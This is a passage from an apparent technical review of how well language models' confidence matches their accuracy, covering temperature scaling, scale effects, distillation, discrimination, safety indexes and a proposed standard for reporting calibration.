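One proposed explanation for why overconfidence may worsen with scale is that a network with no training mistakes left can lower its log loss further by becoming more confident. Suppose a network answers two-option questions, always with a lead of 3 logits, and gets every training question right but only 73% of new ones. Doubling all the leads would lower its log loss on the training questions from 0.049 to 0.002. On new questions, its log loss would rise from 0.86 to 1.62, even though none of its answers would change.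 Larger networks fit their training labels more easily, so they have more opportunity to reduce training loss by becoming more confident.

Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a 110-layer ResNet. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate tenfold, and both test error and test log loss dropped immediately. Log loss then rose for the rest of the run, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, continued to improve calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

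A single temperature corrects this kind of overconfidence almost exactly, because training has mostly just made the logits larger in magnitude. Before temperature scaling, the 110-layer ResNet had more than three times the ECE of LeNet, an older five-layer network. After it, the ResNet had the lower ECE, 1.3% against 2.0%. The correction isn't always this complete. In most of the model families that Minderer and colleagues later tested, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling.

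The same thing probably does not happen when a language model learns to predict text. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over their data are less prone to this overfitting, though fine-tuning can bring it back. In a single pass, each new batch of text works much like a held-out test, so overconfidence immediately raises the training loss. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that calibration error in base models had no relation to accuracy when the models answered directly. A direct test would compare the same language model trained for one pass and for many. The reward training described earlier is a more likely source of overconfidence in current models.

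### Harder questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school entrance exam, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and school reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident.

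This can happen even if a model is perfectly calibrated overall, as in the earlier example of law and chemistry questions. A model that cannot distinguish hard questions from easy ones gives both the same confidence, which is too high for the hard ones and too low for the easy ones.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to test models on questions whose difficulty is apparent. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and asks the model to guess the age of death and say how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. From the narrowest range to the widest, confidence rose only about 56% as much as the true probability.

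The hard-easy effect can make new models look worse calibrated than old ones even if their confidence hasn't changed. Test developers replace questions that models have mastered with harder ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the accuracy of the best models rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year. If each generation faces a new test on which it does badly, each will look overconfident. On a fixed test, however, the questions are easier for a more capable model, so the effect predicts less overconfidence.

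Evidence is mixed on whether model size changes how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this rise on LifeEval as a slope, where 1 means that confidence does not respond to difficulty at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models, but the two groups differ in much more than size. Llama 3.1, the only family with two stated sizes, had a slope of 0.94 at 8 billion parameters and 0.87 at 70 billion, but the larger model had a higher ECE, 0.185 against 0.142. Its confidence was 12 points higher than the smaller model's, while its accuracy was only 5 points higher.

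*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that larger models showed the human pattern, while smaller ones were overconfident on both easy and hard questions. It also cites Lacombe and colleagues, who found that letting models reason for longer made them more overconfident. That finding is hard to reconcile with the reasoning models' good results on LifeEval.

One temperature for all tests can't remove the hard-easy effect in multiple-choice questions, because the hard sets need a temperature above 1 and the easy sets need one below 1. A separate temperature for each set can correct the average confidence. In LifeEval, each guess either falls within the range or doesn't, so confidence can be below 50%. A temperature of 0.5 would lower the average confidence of 34% to 21% and raise the average of 80.5% to 94%, bringing both closer to the true probabilities.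 But for the 5-year and 10-year ranges together, confidence works out from the published averages to about 64%, and the true probability to about 56%. The same temperature would raise that confidence to about 76%, further from the true probability.

### The same accuracy at three sizes

Comparing models at equal accuracy should separate the effect of size from that of difficulty. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 this way. From a hard set of science and mathematics questions, they kept only the 780 that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong, so each model had an accuracy of 0.543. The Brier score got worse (higher) with each increase in model size.

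The comparison has several weaknesses. The three models come from three different developers, so they differ in many ways besides size. The confidence estimates come from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and predict whether its answer is right. Hager and colleagues trained these probes on easy questions. The Brier score also mixes calibration with discrimination, so it can rise without any increase in overconfidence. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably keeps only the easiest and hardest questions.

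The filter also affects the models unequally. On the full set, Llama was right 36.6% of the time and Phi-4 68.0%. If their probes gave much the same confidence to every answer, moving both accuracies to 54.3% would reduce Llama's overconfidence by about 18 points and increase Phi-4's by about 14. On the full set, the order was reversed, and the probes that read the model's state after its answer improved with size, with Brier scores of 0.423, 0.387 and 0.265 from the smallest model to the largest.

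Hager and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different problem of scale, which affects temperature scaling directly. As models approach perfect scores on the available tests, developers run out of questions that the models get wrong. A temperature fitted to a set without mistakes goes towards zero, which makes an overconfident model even more overconfident.

One proposed solution is to create uncertainty artificially by weakening a copy of the model, either by randomly switching off parts of its attention layers (dropout) or by making it unlearn some of the easy questions. The method trains a probe on the weakened copy's answers to easy questions, then uses the probe on the original model. On graduate-level science questions, dropout cut the ECE of Llama's probe from 0.551 to 0.179, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.685 to 0.624. Like a high temperature, the method mostly lowers confidence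 on all questions. On an easy science test, it raised the same probe's ECE from 0.054 to 0.199.

### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another (the teacher). On-policy distillation does this on text the student has written. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied versions in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. The student sees only the question, then answers it and states its confidence. Training then moves the student's probability for each token, including the tokens that state its confidence, towards the teacher's.

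The extra information does not by itself create overconfidence. If x is the question and z is the teacher's extra information, then averaging over every z that could come with that question gives

average of P(right | x, z) = P(right | x).

A student that learned this average would be calibrated. But developers choose z because it helps, so the average chance of success with the chosen z is higher than the student's own. If the student solves half the problems of some kind and the teacher, which is given the solution, solves 98%, the student learns to write "0.98" for problems it fails half the time.

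Zhang and colleagues tested two methods, SDFT and SDPO, on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. SDFT shows the teacher an example answer, and SDPO shows it one of the student's successful attempts. Each cell gives the value before training, after SDFT and after SDPO.

| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
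| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.897, 0.972, 0.935 | 58.7, 48.1, 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 0.971, 0.996, 0.973 | 32.4, 32.0, 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.831, 0.882, 0.949 | 49.3, 43.0, 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 0.911, 0.981, 0.985 | 36.7, 30.5, 30.5 |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts. Accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank every time in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although they write that it widened. ECE also fell each time.

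The damage to discrimination is more serious but less consistent. The share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer had strictly higher confidence fell in two of the four SDFT runs and rose in the other two. For Qwen3-8B on the tool task, SDFT cut it from 40% to 8.5%. The model was giving nearly every answer the same confidence.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters with SDFT, and average confidence stayed close to 1 at every size. They call the wider pattern a "scaling law of miscalibration", though a scaling law normally describes how a quantity changes with size, and confidence hardly changes here. Expected calibration error (ECE) falls with size, contrary to what the name suggests, because ECE equals the error rate when confidence is always 1, and larger models make fewer mistakes.

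Chemistry results for 12 other models point the same way. More accurate models tended to have lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.87. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate (83.8%) and had the lowest ECE, 0.027. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 72.9% and 71.9%, but their ECEs were 0.080 and 0.278, so something other than capability strongly affects calibration. The data support the claim that larger models can remain close to certain when they should not be.

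The proposed remedy, CaOPD, gives the student a better confidence figure to copy. The student attempts each question eight times without help, and a checker measures the share of attempts that succeed. Training then uses that share to replace the confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's extra information. For Qwen3-8B on the tool task, CaOPD lowered ECE from 0.321 with ordinary SDFT to 0.228 and raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.6%. Average confidence almost exactly matched accuracy, so the remaining error comes from some answers being too confident and others not confident enough.

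CaOPD can also overcorrect. After this training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was correct about 58% of the time, but its average confidence was about 30%, making it underconfident by nearly 30 points. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless present the low confidence as an honest reflection of the model's limits.

Temperature scaling can't replace this kind of retraining when a model states a confidence of exactly 1 for everything, because no temperature changes a probability of 1. It could still help where some variation in confidence remains, as it does after SDPO on chemistry. Zhang and colleagues did not include a fitted temperature in their comparison, so it is still unclear how much of the problem requires retraining.

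### Errors that build up in long text

Cao and colleagues study a kind of calibration that concerns whole texts instead of answers. A model p is entropy calibrated when

average of −log p(text the model writes) = average of −log p(text people write).

The left side is the model's entropy, or how uncertain it is about its own text. The right side is its log loss on human text. A model is underconfident if its entropy is too high, which tends to make its text incoherent, and overconfident if its entropy is too low, which tends to make its text repetitive.

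This is the condition for a best temperature of 1, applied to whole texts. If we raise the probability of every text to the power β and renormalise, the slope of the log loss at β = 1 is

log loss − entropy.

When a model's average entropy equals its log loss, no small change in temperature would lower the loss. When the entropy is higher than the log loss, a temperature below 1 would lower it.

In earlier work, Braverman and colleagues found that the entropy of a model's generated text matches its log loss on human text in the first steps. This is indirect evidence that learning to predict text does not inflate confidence. As the text grows longer, entropy per step rises, while log loss per step on human text stays roughly constant. The model always continues human text during training, but when it generates text it continues its own, and small mistakes lead to larger ones.

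To predict how this changes with scale, Cao and colleagues imagine a very simple model that has counted m training tokens. The i-th most common token appears with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so rare tokens make up more of the text when α is smaller. The model's text makes sense until it produces a token that appeared only once in training, and then becomes incoherent.

The tokens seen exactly once are mostly those with an expected count near 1. Setting m/i^α to about 1 gives i ≈ m^(1/α), so the number of such tokens grows in proportion to m^(1/α). Each makes up 1/m of the training text, so the chance of producing one at any step is proportional to

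m^(1/α − 1).

With α = 1.5, eight times as much data halves this chance. With α = 1.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much.

Cao and colleagues compared this prediction with the entropy of base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The exponents in the table describe how fast calibration error changes with scale. An exponent of zero means no change, and a more negative exponent means faster improvement.

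| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Solutions to coding problems | 1.5 | −0.33 | About −0.2 | About −0.35 |

The prediction is roughly right, but three kinds of text are too few to establish the link with α. The prediction is also about the amount of training data, while the measured exponents are for the number of parameters, on the assumption that the two grow together. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

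These base models have too much entropy at every size, so they are underconfident on long text, and increasing model size mostly doesn't correct this. Instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss. The largest tuned models have too little entropy, which makes them overconfident. In the Qwen2.5 family, tuning lowered entropy more in larger models, as one would expect if overconfidence grew with scale, but this pattern did not hold reliably in other families.

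About the same sampling temperature, below 1, brings entropy down to the right level for base models of every size, but it also raises log loss, as described earlier. Cao and colleagues prove that a more elaborate correction could avoid this increase by adjusting the probability of each possible next token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. The proof assumes that another model can predict this uncertainty accurately, and the procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

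## What an easy repair implies for calibration as a safety property

Fitting one temperature takes seconds and often removes most of a language model's measured overconfidence. There are four views of what this means for safety. The first is that calibration is valuable as a safety measure because it doesn't simply rise with capability. The second is that any error one number can remove is too shallow for its removal to count as safety progress. The third is that the raw error still matters, because people use a system as its developer delivers it, often without access to the logits. The fourth is that a model should be judged by its discrimination and the error that remains after scaling. The choice matters because these measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

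### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions, state a confidence with every answer, and get 140 right. Model A always states 0.9. Model B states 0.99 on half the questions and gets 95% of those right, and states 0.9 on the other half and gets 45% right. A's ECE is 0.20. B's is

0.5 × |0.99 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.45| = 0.245.

We can then fit a temperature to each model's stated confidence, after converting it to log-odds as Shen did. A's best temperature is 2.6, which lowers every confidence to 0.7 and the ECE to zero. B's is 2.8, which lowers its two confidences to 0.84 and 0.69 and leaves an ECE of about 0.175. B's first group needs a temperature of only 1.6, while the confidence in its second group should fall below one half, which no temperature can achieve.

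A therefore has the lower ECE both before and after scaling, yet B is more useful. If people review the less confident half of B's answers, they see 55 of its 60 mistakes, and the answers they don't review are 95% right. A's confidence doesn't help them choose which half to review. A random half would contain about 30 of its mistakes, and the rest would be only 70% right.

| | A, raw | A, scaled | B, raw | B, scaled |
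|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.200 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.175 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.182 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of the unreviewed half | 70% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Points per question at a threshold of 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.375 |

The last row shows the score for hypothetical software that accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. Before scaling, the software accepts every answer from both models and loses an average of half a point per question. After scaling, it rejects all of A's answers and accepts only the more accurate half of B's. Scaling therefore turns B's loss into a gain, even though it leaves most of B's ECE in place.

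Fitting a second parameter would remove B's remaining error. Platt scaling with a multiplier of 1.31 and an offset of −3.08 gives confidences of 0.95 and 0.45 and an ECE of zero. B's original confidences therefore already contain the information needed to correct them, and the error left after temperature scaling comes from the limits of using a single temperature. No rescaling can improve A any further.

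### Independence from capability

Ren and colleagues want safety research to improve models in ways that ordinary capability gains would not. If a safety benchmark rises with capability, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as a safety advance, a practice they call safetywashing. The property the benchmark measures will probably also improve without dedicated safety research, so researchers could spend their effort better elsewhere. RMS calibration error is only weakly related to accuracy, so it meets their standard, but the Brier score does not.

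Ren and colleagues prefer a metric that controls for capability to a norm of using the Brier score only to compare methods on the same model. They argue that such norms don't last. Early research on corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted to measures that did not. They describe RMS calibration error as essentially the Brier score without the refinement term.

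This is a good reason to prefer RMS error when comparing the calibration of different models, and temperature scaling strengthens it, since the average correlation with accuracy was close to zero after scaling. But a low correlation with capability rules out only one way of being misled. Ren and colleagues say that it doesn't show a benchmark is good, and random numbers would have a low correlation too. In the two-model example, B's advantage is entirely in the refinement term, which is 0.148 for B and 0.210 for A. RMS error leaves that term out, so it ranks A first.

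Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also argue that more capable models will not become calibrated by themselves. They rely partly on Cao and colleagues' study of long texts, which they take to show that larger models are no better calibrated. But that study measured entropy calibration rather than confidence in an answer, and the error shrank with size in its two newer model families. The correlations for RMS error are more direct evidence.

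### Whether an easy repair counts as progress

Ren and colleagues mention, but do not pursue, that most arguments against calibration research are that it is "too easy or not sufficiently important". Hu, Zhang and colleagues make a related complaint, calling narrow fixes in general "patches, not cures". One of their examples is raising the sampling temperature, which makes the output more varied but does not teach the model which requests call for variety and which have a single right answer. A fitted calibration temperature has the same weakness, because it lowers A's confidence to 0.7 everywhere without giving A any way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

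The complaint is fair when someone claims research progress. If a new training method cuts ECE from 0.20 to 0.05, and fitting a single temperature would have done the same, the method improves calibration no more than a developer already could with little effort. Any such claim needs a fitted temperature as its baseline, and several of the training methods described earlier lack that comparison.

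The complaint is much weaker as a claim about risk. The harm from an overconfident answer depends on the confidence that a person or program acted on, so an easy correction doesn't help if nobody made it. The repair is also easy only if the developer has labelled questions that resemble the ones the model will meet, the model gets some of them wrong, and a temperature can change its confidences. Temperatures fitted to general instructions left the average calibration error of four models almost unchanged on exam questions, and no temperature can lower a stated confidence of 100%.

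Routing each question to a specialised model, or adding a filter that catches false statements, moves the calibration problem to another component without solving it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues point out that the router needs a reliable estimate of which model will do best, and the filter needs a reliable estimate of how likely a statement is to be false.

### What reaches the user

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a model's confidence: its token probabilities, the numbers it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Users and most programs that act on a model's output receive only the text. They tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. In legal work, for example, models have presented invented court decisions with complete confidence.

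This is a strong argument for measuring raw error, but for chat users the raw error that matters is the error in the confidence they receive, including any correction the developer has already applied. An ECE computed from logits describes something these users never see, and correcting those logits afterwards for an evaluation doesn't change the answer's wording. Kev-9B, which comes with a temperature of 2.30, should therefore be measured at that temperature.

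In principle, users could rescale stated confidence themselves, using a set of labelled answers. When Wu and colleagues did this for the five models described earlier, a fairly small set was enough to get most of the gain for one of them, but few chatbot users will collect even that.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that users might want some overconfidence, and accept that people often prefer direct answers to hedged ones. They reply that a developer can keep uncertainty out of the answer and still use it to trigger a search, a clarifying question or a human review. In that case the developer usually has the logits, and a fitted temperature can help. But they also cite evidence that users overestimate a model's accuracy when they can't see its uncertainty.

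Average calibration can miss the most serious problems in software that takes many steps. An overconfident mistake at one step carries into the next, and a test of the final answer won't show where it began. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite work showing that frontier models can take particular actions at very low rates. Even a very dangerous action has almost no effect on ECE if it occurs once in 10,000 cases.

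### Whether confidence finds the mistakes

Hu's study of content-moderation models also tested how well confidence can direct human review. Hu ranked each model's decisions by confidence, passed the less confident half to a hypothetical reviewer, and measured the error rate on the half that stayed automated. Each decision has only two options, so temperature scaling cannot change the ranking. The error rate therefore stays the same whatever share of decisions is automated, and so do the rates of false alarms and missed harms.

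The table shows four of the six models. The last column follows from the two error rates before it. Choosing items at random would give 50%.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Error rate, no review | Error rate on the automated half | Share of mistakes sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
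| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had the same ECE before scaling and almost the same afterwards. When half the items were sent for review, 4.4% of Qwen's remaining decisions were wrong, compared with 24.7% of OLMo's. Much of this gap comes from Qwen's higher accuracy, but its confidence scores also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better. Hu treats the Qwen result as indicative because that model ran only once and with mixed numerical precision.

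ECE also doesn't show which kind of mistake a moderator makes. OLMo let through 54% of the harmful items, and Qwen only 9%. Four models built for moderation had an average ECE of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models, yet one of the four, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm.

Whether such misses matter depends on the setting. If a share π of the content is harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost per item is

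(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + πλ × miss rate.

If 5% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, the weighted error is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, so OLMo is the better choice even though it misses more harmful content. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the figures become 0.36 and 0.22, and Qwen is better. Calibration is not part of this formula, but it matters when a system uses a fixed threshold, such as sending every decision below 90% confidence to a person, because scaling changes how many decisions fall below the threshold.

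Discrimination is the most useful measure, but it may follow capability, which would make it easier to safetywash than calibration. The area under Hu's review curve ranks the six general-purpose models in exactly the order of their accuracy. This is partly because a model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower curve even if its confidence is useless. AUROC doesn't automatically improve when a model makes fewer mistakes, but Kadavath and colleagues found that it also rose with model size. Ren and colleagues compared only RMS error and the Brier score with accuracy, so their results don't settle whether AUROC would pass their test.

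### Confident mistakes about causes

Confidence is least useful for review when a model's mistakes carry high confidence. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) found many such mistakes when they asked 12 open models whether one thing directly causes another. They checked the answers against six published causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test, the graph has no arrow from exposure to the test, because exposure acts only through infection.

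The models answered "yes" too often. They reported a direct cause for 40.0% of the pairs with only an indirect link, 36.0% of the pairs where the arrow ran the other way, and 28.2% of the other pairs without an arrow. In each group, 78% to 85% of these false reports had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Some may be defensible, since each graph reflects one group of experts' choices about what to include.

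Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones. Both are below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones, and temperature scaling cannot reverse that order. This may be because real arrows are rare, so most "yes" answers are wrong and most "no" answers are right, and because the models stated higher confidence when they said "yes".

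Token probabilities were a little better, with an AUROC of about 0.6, but were often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. For Gemma-4-31B, raising the temperature lowered ECE and the Brier score but left AUROC nearly unchanged. This study's ECE averages squared gaps, so its values aren't comparable with the others given here. The larger models' average ECE of 0.217 for token probabilities corresponds to a typical gap of roughly 0.47.

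Agreement between five differently worded prompts worked best for the larger models, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its advantage over the other sources of confidence was not statistically significant across the six graphs. Keeping only the arrows on which at least 80% of the prompts agreed cut the number of predicted arrows by 45% and raised the share that were correct from 25% to 33%. In Hu's moderation results, however, a related method, agreement between repeated answers, was worse than token probabilities at ranking mistakes. The best source of confidence seems to depend on the task, so evaluators have to measure discrimination for each task.

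### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

Training a model to recognise its own mistakes looks like a deeper repair than rescaling. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches. They trained each of ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

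The correlation between confidence and accuracy, the usual measure of success, was 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence as a number and 0.73 when the researchers read the trained prediction from the model's internal state. Some of that improvement may come from the change in how confidence was measured rather than from the training.

The researchers then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or only consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours one option over the others. With M options and an entropy of H over them,

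consistency = 1 − H / ln M.

A model that reliably picks a wrong answer has high consistency but low accuracy. If it assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the three others, its accuracy by this definition is 0.01, while its consistency is 0.88.

Near the training data, confidence followed accuracy. For one model trained on arithmetic, the two had a correlation of 0.99 on new problems whose difficulty lay between the levels it had trained on. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on unfamiliar medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and only 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than accuracy on science and medical questions.

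Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal signal that the belief is false. On familiar topics, it can learn where it usually fails, as an outside observer could from a list of its results. On other topics, it has only the strength of its own preference, which is close to what its token probabilities already show. Training a model to predict its mistakes may therefore add little to a well-fitted temperature away from its training data, despite taking more resources. The experiments used small models that answered without reasoning, and a model that can work through a problem or look up the answer may catch more of its mistakes.

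### Better scores without better self-knowledge

A model's calibration score can improve without its confidence scores becoming any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the extreme case, the model gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Less obvious cases can arise without any intention to deceive.

A developer can lower calibration error by changing the prompt. In the causal study, asking Gemma-4-E4B to reason briefly before answering lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on three of the graphs, but did not consistently improve AUROC. An instruction never to state more than 70% would give model A a perfect calibration score without any fitting.

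The choice of questions has a similar effect, because a model whose confidence never changes looks well calibrated on any test where its accuracy matches that confidence. Averaging over several tasks hides overconfidence on some and underconfidence on others. Training on questions close to the test produces the local knowledge that Yax and colleagues describe.

Unreadable confidence statements can also distort the result. Some models don't always state their confidence in a form that software can read, and an evaluator who drops those answers tests each model on a different set of questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends reporting how often the software could read a number in each test condition, and leaving out averages for conditions where it rarely could. It also warns against treating results from one prompt wording as properties of the model.

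Measuring discrimination reveals most of these tricks. If ECE falls but AUROC and the error rate after review stay the same, the confidence scores fit the test better but are no more useful for finding mistakes. AUROC alone is not enough, because the raw version of B would have received full credit even though software with a threshold of 0.8 accepted every one of its answers.

### Safety indexes and system cards

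At least one public safety index includes calibration. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, launched in late 2025 and described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Five cover help with dangerous biology, resistance to jailbreaks, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in text-based games. The sixth tests calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions mentioned earlier. It scores the confidence as stated, and the newsletter describes no rescaling.

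Stated confidence suits an index about deployed systems because users can see it. The choice of test is less suitable. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, and the best models' accuracy on this exam has risen from below 10% to over 60%. With that rise, a model that was always certain would have cut its calibration error from above 90 points to below 40 just by answering more questions correctly. If the six tests count equally and use the same scale, that would lower its Risk Index by more than 8 points. The safest model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 33.6. In a study from the same organisation, Ren and colleagues warn about this kind of link with capability.

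Developers mostly leave calibration out of their own reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports or model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, either raw or rescaled. The researchers present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also wrote in November 2026 that no major release since GPT-4 had explicitly evaluated calibration.

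Both groups want every benchmark to report a calibration score beside accuracy, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want reviewers to treat a missing score as a methodological flaw. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also ask developers to resume publishing calibration curves to show the effect of post-training. More reporting would help, but adding only one column could mislead. An ECE column would rank model A above model B, and a Brier score column would mostly repeat the accuracy column.

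### A reporting standard

The evidence supports reporting five figures together. Except for the results under distribution shift, an evaluator can get all of them from one set of labelled answers by fitting the temperature on one half and testing on the other.

| Figure | What it measures | What a reader would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error, as delivered | The miscalibration that users and fixed thresholds meet | Overconfidence that the developer could have repaired and didn't |
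| Fitted temperature | The size and direction of the average error | Whether the model needs more confidence or less |
| Residual error on new questions | What one number cannot repair | Whether a more flexible method is worth trying |
| Residual by task and under distribution shift | How far the repair carries over | Errors that cancel when tasks are pooled |
| Discrimination | How well confidence separates right from wrong | That a perfectly calibrated model may be no help in review |

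The raw error should be reported with the exact prompt and the source of the confidence scores, because token probabilities and stated confidence can give opposite impressions of the same model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also recommends at least one signed figure, such as average confidence minus accuracy. ECE is the same for a model that is 10 points too confident and one that is 10 points too cautious, though overconfidence is usually more dangerous.

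A fitted temperature means little unless the reader knows which data it was fitted on, because the best value for the same model can be 1 on one test and 9 on another. To test the repair under distribution shift, the evaluator should keep the temperature fixed and apply it to tasks not used in the fit. Refitting it for each task instead shows how well the repair could work with new labels, which is a more favourable result. If a model returns only text, the evaluator can convert its stated confidence to log-odds and follow the same procedure. If the model is wrong more than half the time, Platt scaling is the fairer test of what a simple repair can do.

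Reports of residual calibration error should include the number of test questions and the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. With fewer than 500 answers, a residual below about 10 percentage points is hard to distinguish from zero.

AUROC is the natural summary of discrimination, but the error rate after people review a fixed share of answers is easier to interpret. That error rate favors accurate models. Reporting the share of mistakes the review would catch removes some of this advantage, and when people review half the answers, that share can be compared with the 50% expected from reviewing a random half.

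Developers can also use these figures to decide what to do next. If the residual is low overall but large on individual tasks, each task needs its own temperature. For Model B, which has a residual of 0.175 and an AUROC of 0.80, it is worth fitting a second parameter. Model A has no residual but an AUROC of 0.5, so its developer would have to change the model or find another source of confidence, such as agreement between its answers to differently worded prompts.
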